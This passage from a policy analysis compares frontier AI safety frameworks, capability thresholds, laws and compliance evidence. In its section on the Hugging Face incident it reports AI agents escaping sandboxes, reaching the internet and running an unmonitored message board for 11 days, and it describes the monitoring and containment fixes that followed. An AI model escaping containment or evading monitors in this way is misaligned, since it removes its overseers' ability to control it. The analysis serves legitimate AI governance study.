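95% confidence would be far too low for a catastrophic risk, and reviewers can't yet reach even that for some claims, such as that a model isn't hiding a dangerous capability. A safety case also doesn't settle what "safe enough" means.

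People can also write a safety case to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that it had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. A frontier developer that has released several models without a disaster could make the same mistake, so it should pay at least one reviewer to argue that the next model is unsafe.

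## Who uses these frameworks, and do they reduce harm?

Leading developers mention NIST and similar bodies in their safety policies, mainly in connection with ordinary security. But a developer can mention a framework without following it, and even following it carefully may not make anyone safer. Outsiders can check only part of what the companies do, and it isn't clear whether anyone has measured the AI RMF's effect on harm.

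### Where developers mention the frameworks

OpenAI names outside standards in two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy like the *Preparedness Framework*.

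| Document | Outside material it names | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | ISO 27001, SOC 2, FedRAMP and NIST's SP 800-53 | Security controls |
| Frontier Governance Framework | The AI RMF and ISO 42001 | General approach to risk |
| Frontier Governance Framework | ISO 27001 and SOC 2, among others | Protecting weights and data |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | RAND's SL4 | Recommended security for very capable models |

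ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is one for managing AI. SOC 2 is a type of auditor's report on a company's controls, and FedRAMP is the US government's approval scheme for cloud services.

OpenAI's vaguest reference is to the AI RMF. The company says its approach is "informed by" the framework but doesn't name any of the framework's 72 outcomes, so a reader can't tell which ones it applies. Its references to security standards are more useful, because outside auditors examine companies for SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates.

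Counting mentions can also understate how much a company uses these frameworks. The main text of Anthropic's version 3.0 doesn't mention NIST, ISO or ATT&CK. But Anthropic used ATT&CK to study accounts it had banned, and it holds an ISO 42001 certificate from an accredited auditor.

ATT&CK seems to matter more in developers' daily work than in their published commitments. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), companies often use it, along with the Cyber Kill Chain and STRIDE, to work out how attackers might use their models. They look for the steps that hold attackers back most, then test whether a model helps with them.

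### How capability thresholds differ from outcomes

Developers built their own policies mainly around capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies and defines the thresholds as the points at which specific AI capabilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

An AI RMF outcome such as Measure 2.7, on security and resilience, applies to a system whatever it can do. A threshold works as an if-then rule, like these two for cybersecurity from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework:

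| Level | If the model can... | Then OpenAI... |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Needs adequate safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Needs safeguards during development too, and halts development until it has specified them |

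The second column gives a test result that should stop a release, which Manage 1.1 does not. But the rule depends on how much protection counts as adequate, and OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance, so the policy "isn't much of a commitment". This is the problem of risk tolerance again, although OpenAI has at least tied it to a described capability.

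Companies also set their thresholds in different places. Amazon's cyberattack threshold covers help for a "moderately skilled" person, while one of Meta's covers a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company, so a model could cross Amazon's without crossing Meta's. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that its members haven't agreed on what "significant" help means, or on which defences count as state of the art. Their thresholds also generally leave out help for highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who may be able to cause the most harm.

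Measuring a capability can be harder than describing it. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on sabotage risk so that it wouldn't depend on that judgement alone. OpenAI has sometimes taken a different precaution, treating a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

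Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels" for the most serious threats. In an April 2026 update to its announcement, it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas (Google DeepMind, 2025). An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes these as an improvement but criticizes the new governance section as thin and the company as still relying on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

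### Thresholds under pressure

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold and paused work on it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training intended for deployment and put its largest training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it.

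The threshold probably influenced OpenAI's decision, since the pause matches the rule, but the Hugging Face attack only weeks earlier had given the company other reasons to slow down. In August, OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, saying it no longer suited the systems being built. The company may well be right, but the framework is less reassuring if OpenAI can rewrite it just as it starts to matter.

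Anthropic has weakened the link between thresholds and consequences. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0 separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own. Anthropic promises to delay development if it clearly leads in highly capable models, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it doesn't yet match.

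Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. The argument is serious, but the new policy gives the public less protection in the most worrying case, a close race in which some developers have weak safeguards.

### What the laws add

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to describe in it how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. It doesn't require them to adopt the AI RMF or any other particular standard, so a short statement like OpenAI's "informed by" may largely meet this part of the law.

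Anthropic notes that under SB 53, developers face monetary penalties if they don't honour the commitments in their frameworks. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with the law, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary policy. Anthropic says its voluntary policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. A company can therefore set more ambitious goals in the voluntary document without making all of them legally binding, so whether a promise is binding can depend on which document it appears in.

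The definitions can differ too. In its voluntary policy, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The law also covers much smaller disasters, so OpenAI's legal framework includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

Texas offers an incentive instead. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since 1 January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. This gives companies a good reason to document their use of NIST's guidance. It does less to reduce frontier risk, because the profile leaves out loss of control and substantial compliance is hard to judge when the profile lists about 200 optional actions.

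The EU Code of Practice is more specific about security. Signatories have to define which attackers their safeguards should withstand, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. OpenAI's framework, which is also its public summary for the Code, lists encryption of unreleased weights, approval by several people, staff screening and independent security audits. An assessor could check each of these, but would need details that the public version leaves out, such as how many people can access the weights.

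*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. If so, the main effect of the enacted laws is to stop companies from quietly abandoning practices they already follow.

Even full compliance might not reduce risks enough. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework based mainly on the EU Code, with some material from SB 53, but warned that it didn't believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels. METR wrote it to help companies meet legal requirements and wouldn't have recommended it otherwise.

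### Do companies do what they promise?

The most systematic evidence concerns the 2023 White House commitments, which seven companies made initially and nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six, which each scored at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

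Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%, which means that the other five averaged about

(17% × 16) ÷ 5 ≈ 54%.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company with excellent security would score zero if it never discussed it, and a company with careless staff might score well because its web page is impressive. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some security details private, so the low scores on weight security don't prove that the weights are poorly guarded, but they do show that the public has little basis for believing the weights are well guarded.

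The researchers partly blame the commitments themselves, which were often vaguely worded and had no system for monitoring the companies or informing the public. More than two years later, it was still highly uncertain from public information how far the companies had kept their promises.

Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and found four:

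- It finished one round of evaluations three days late.
- It changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the rules required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
- Tests in one area weren't designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. The third is the most worrying, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic could identify the lapses because the original policy was specific. It responded by tracking compliance better and making the policy more flexible, such as by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The longer interval may allow time for better tests, but a more flexible policy also makes lapses harder to find.

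Anthropic now plans to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good. Similarly, an ISO 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, including roles, oversight and information for users, but doesn't certify that any particular model is safe.

### Safeguards on paper before the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face incident is the best available case for comparing what a framework says with what happened. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 already included limits on internet access, sandboxes, monitoring by other AI models, and tests of whether a model could get past weaker versions of the controls. These were close to the safeguards that could have prevented or shortened the attack in July 2026. But OpenAI listed them only as examples and said it might not apply them to any given launch.

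On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) released its Frontier Governance Framework, which describes the company's models as running in sandboxes with outgoing connections restricted by default. This may have accurately described the design, but agents still reached the internet that month.

Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because, according to the company's chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. Any policy that ties safeguards to capability has this weakness, since a developer that underestimates a model will also apply too few safeguards. Developers should therefore apply some basic safeguards to every powerful agent before anyone has measured its abilities.

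OpenAI has since tightened its practice. Its new monitoring looks for worrying activity in every token that a model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. In July the alert came 11 days after the agents set up their main message board. If the system meets its target, it would be about 500 times faster:

(11 × 24 × 60) ÷ 30 ≈ 530.

The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost, so a company under commercial pressure has a strong reason to skip it. OpenAI made it a requirement for reinforcement learning on its most capable models.

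OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. These practices resemble the lifecycle approach, with internal use treated as its own stage. OpenAI made these changes only after a serious incident prompted them, although most of the ideas had been available for years.

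### Does following a framework prevent breaches?

Evidence on whether frameworks reduce harm should be better in cybersecurity than in AI, because thousands of organisations use cybersecurity frameworks and attackers break into some of those organisations every year. Specific controls are easier to study than a framework as flexible as the CSF.

Cyber Essentials is a British certification scheme with five basic technical controls, including prompt security updates and limits on user access. The UK government says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance. This is encouraging, but some of the difference may come from the kind of organisation that joins, since a company that cares enough about security to get certified probably does many other things well.

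An invented example shows how misleading this self-selection can be. Suppose there are 1,000 careful companies, of which 5% suffer a breach each year, and 1,000 careless ones, of which 15% do. A new framework has no effect at all, but 800 of the careful companies adopt it and only 200 of the careless ones. The breach rates are then

adopters: (800 × 5% + 200 × 15%) ÷ 1,000 = 7%
non-adopters: (200 × 5% + 800 × 15%) ÷ 1,000 = 13%.

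The useless framework appears to cut breaches almost in half.

Under-reporting can make a framework look less effective than it is. Suppose a framework reduces real breaches from 10 to 6 for every 100 companies, but also raises the share that companies notice from 50% to 90%. Adopters then report 5.4 breaches and non-adopters report 5, so the framework looks slightly harmful. Companies may also choose not to report breaches they notice.

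Insurers' data help with the second problem, because a company has a financial reason to report a loss that its policy covers. But insurers see only the companies they agree to insure, and they often learn about a company's controls from a form the company filled in. Espionage may also never lead to a claim, which matters for frontier developers because a foreign intelligence service could copy a model's weights without causing any immediate loss.

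A better study would follow similar companies that adopted the same control at different times, perhaps because a customer or regulator set different deadlines. If breaches fell at each company soon after its own deadline, general carefulness would be less likely to explain the drop.

### Could anyone test the AI RMF?

It isn't clear whether anyone has done a comparable study of the AI RMF. Such a study could be feasible for common harms, such as unfair lending decisions, because many companies make loans and researchers can count the errors. There are too few frontier developers and too few disasters to study catastrophic risk from frontier models this way.

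Suppose six of the twelve companies on METR's list follow the AI RMF closely, and that doing so halves their yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%. Over five years, we would expect 1.5 incidents among those six companies and 3 among the other six. With so few incidents, there would still be about a 31% chance that the first group had at least as many as the second, which could make the framework look ineffective even though it had halved the risk.

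Defenders of the AI RMF therefore tend to point to other benefits, such as the common language that industry associations praised in the letter ABA Banking Journal reported. A common language is useful because a developer, a customer and an auditor who all mean the same thing by Measure 2.7 can argue about the evidence instead of the terms. The framework can also be the starting point for an audit if someone adds specific controls and a pass mark.

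Critics can reply that a common language also makes it easier to produce convincing paperwork. A company can match every policy to an AI RMF outcome without changing what its engineers do. The July incident supports this worry, since OpenAI had named the AI RMF as an influence less than two months earlier. But we don't know which outcomes OpenAI applied or what would have happened without them, so this one failure doesn't prove the framework is useless.

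The other common criticism is that official frameworks change too slowly. NIST's 2023 text is still in use, while Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.3 in about three months. But a company that can revise its policy within weeks can also weaken it that quickly. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, gave lower priority to safety drills in favour of continuous testing, and 18 months later NIST, NSA and CISA recommended drills for companies that train AI agents.

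Researchers could learn more by measuring what happens before a disaster. An auditor could try to copy a dummy file of weights out of a developer's network, or have an agent break a rule in a controlled test, and record how long the staff take to notice and stop it. Running the test before and after a developer adopts a control would show whether the control improves detection. Developers could get results in weeks and compare them with each other's, though the results wouldn't prove that the control prevents catastrophes.
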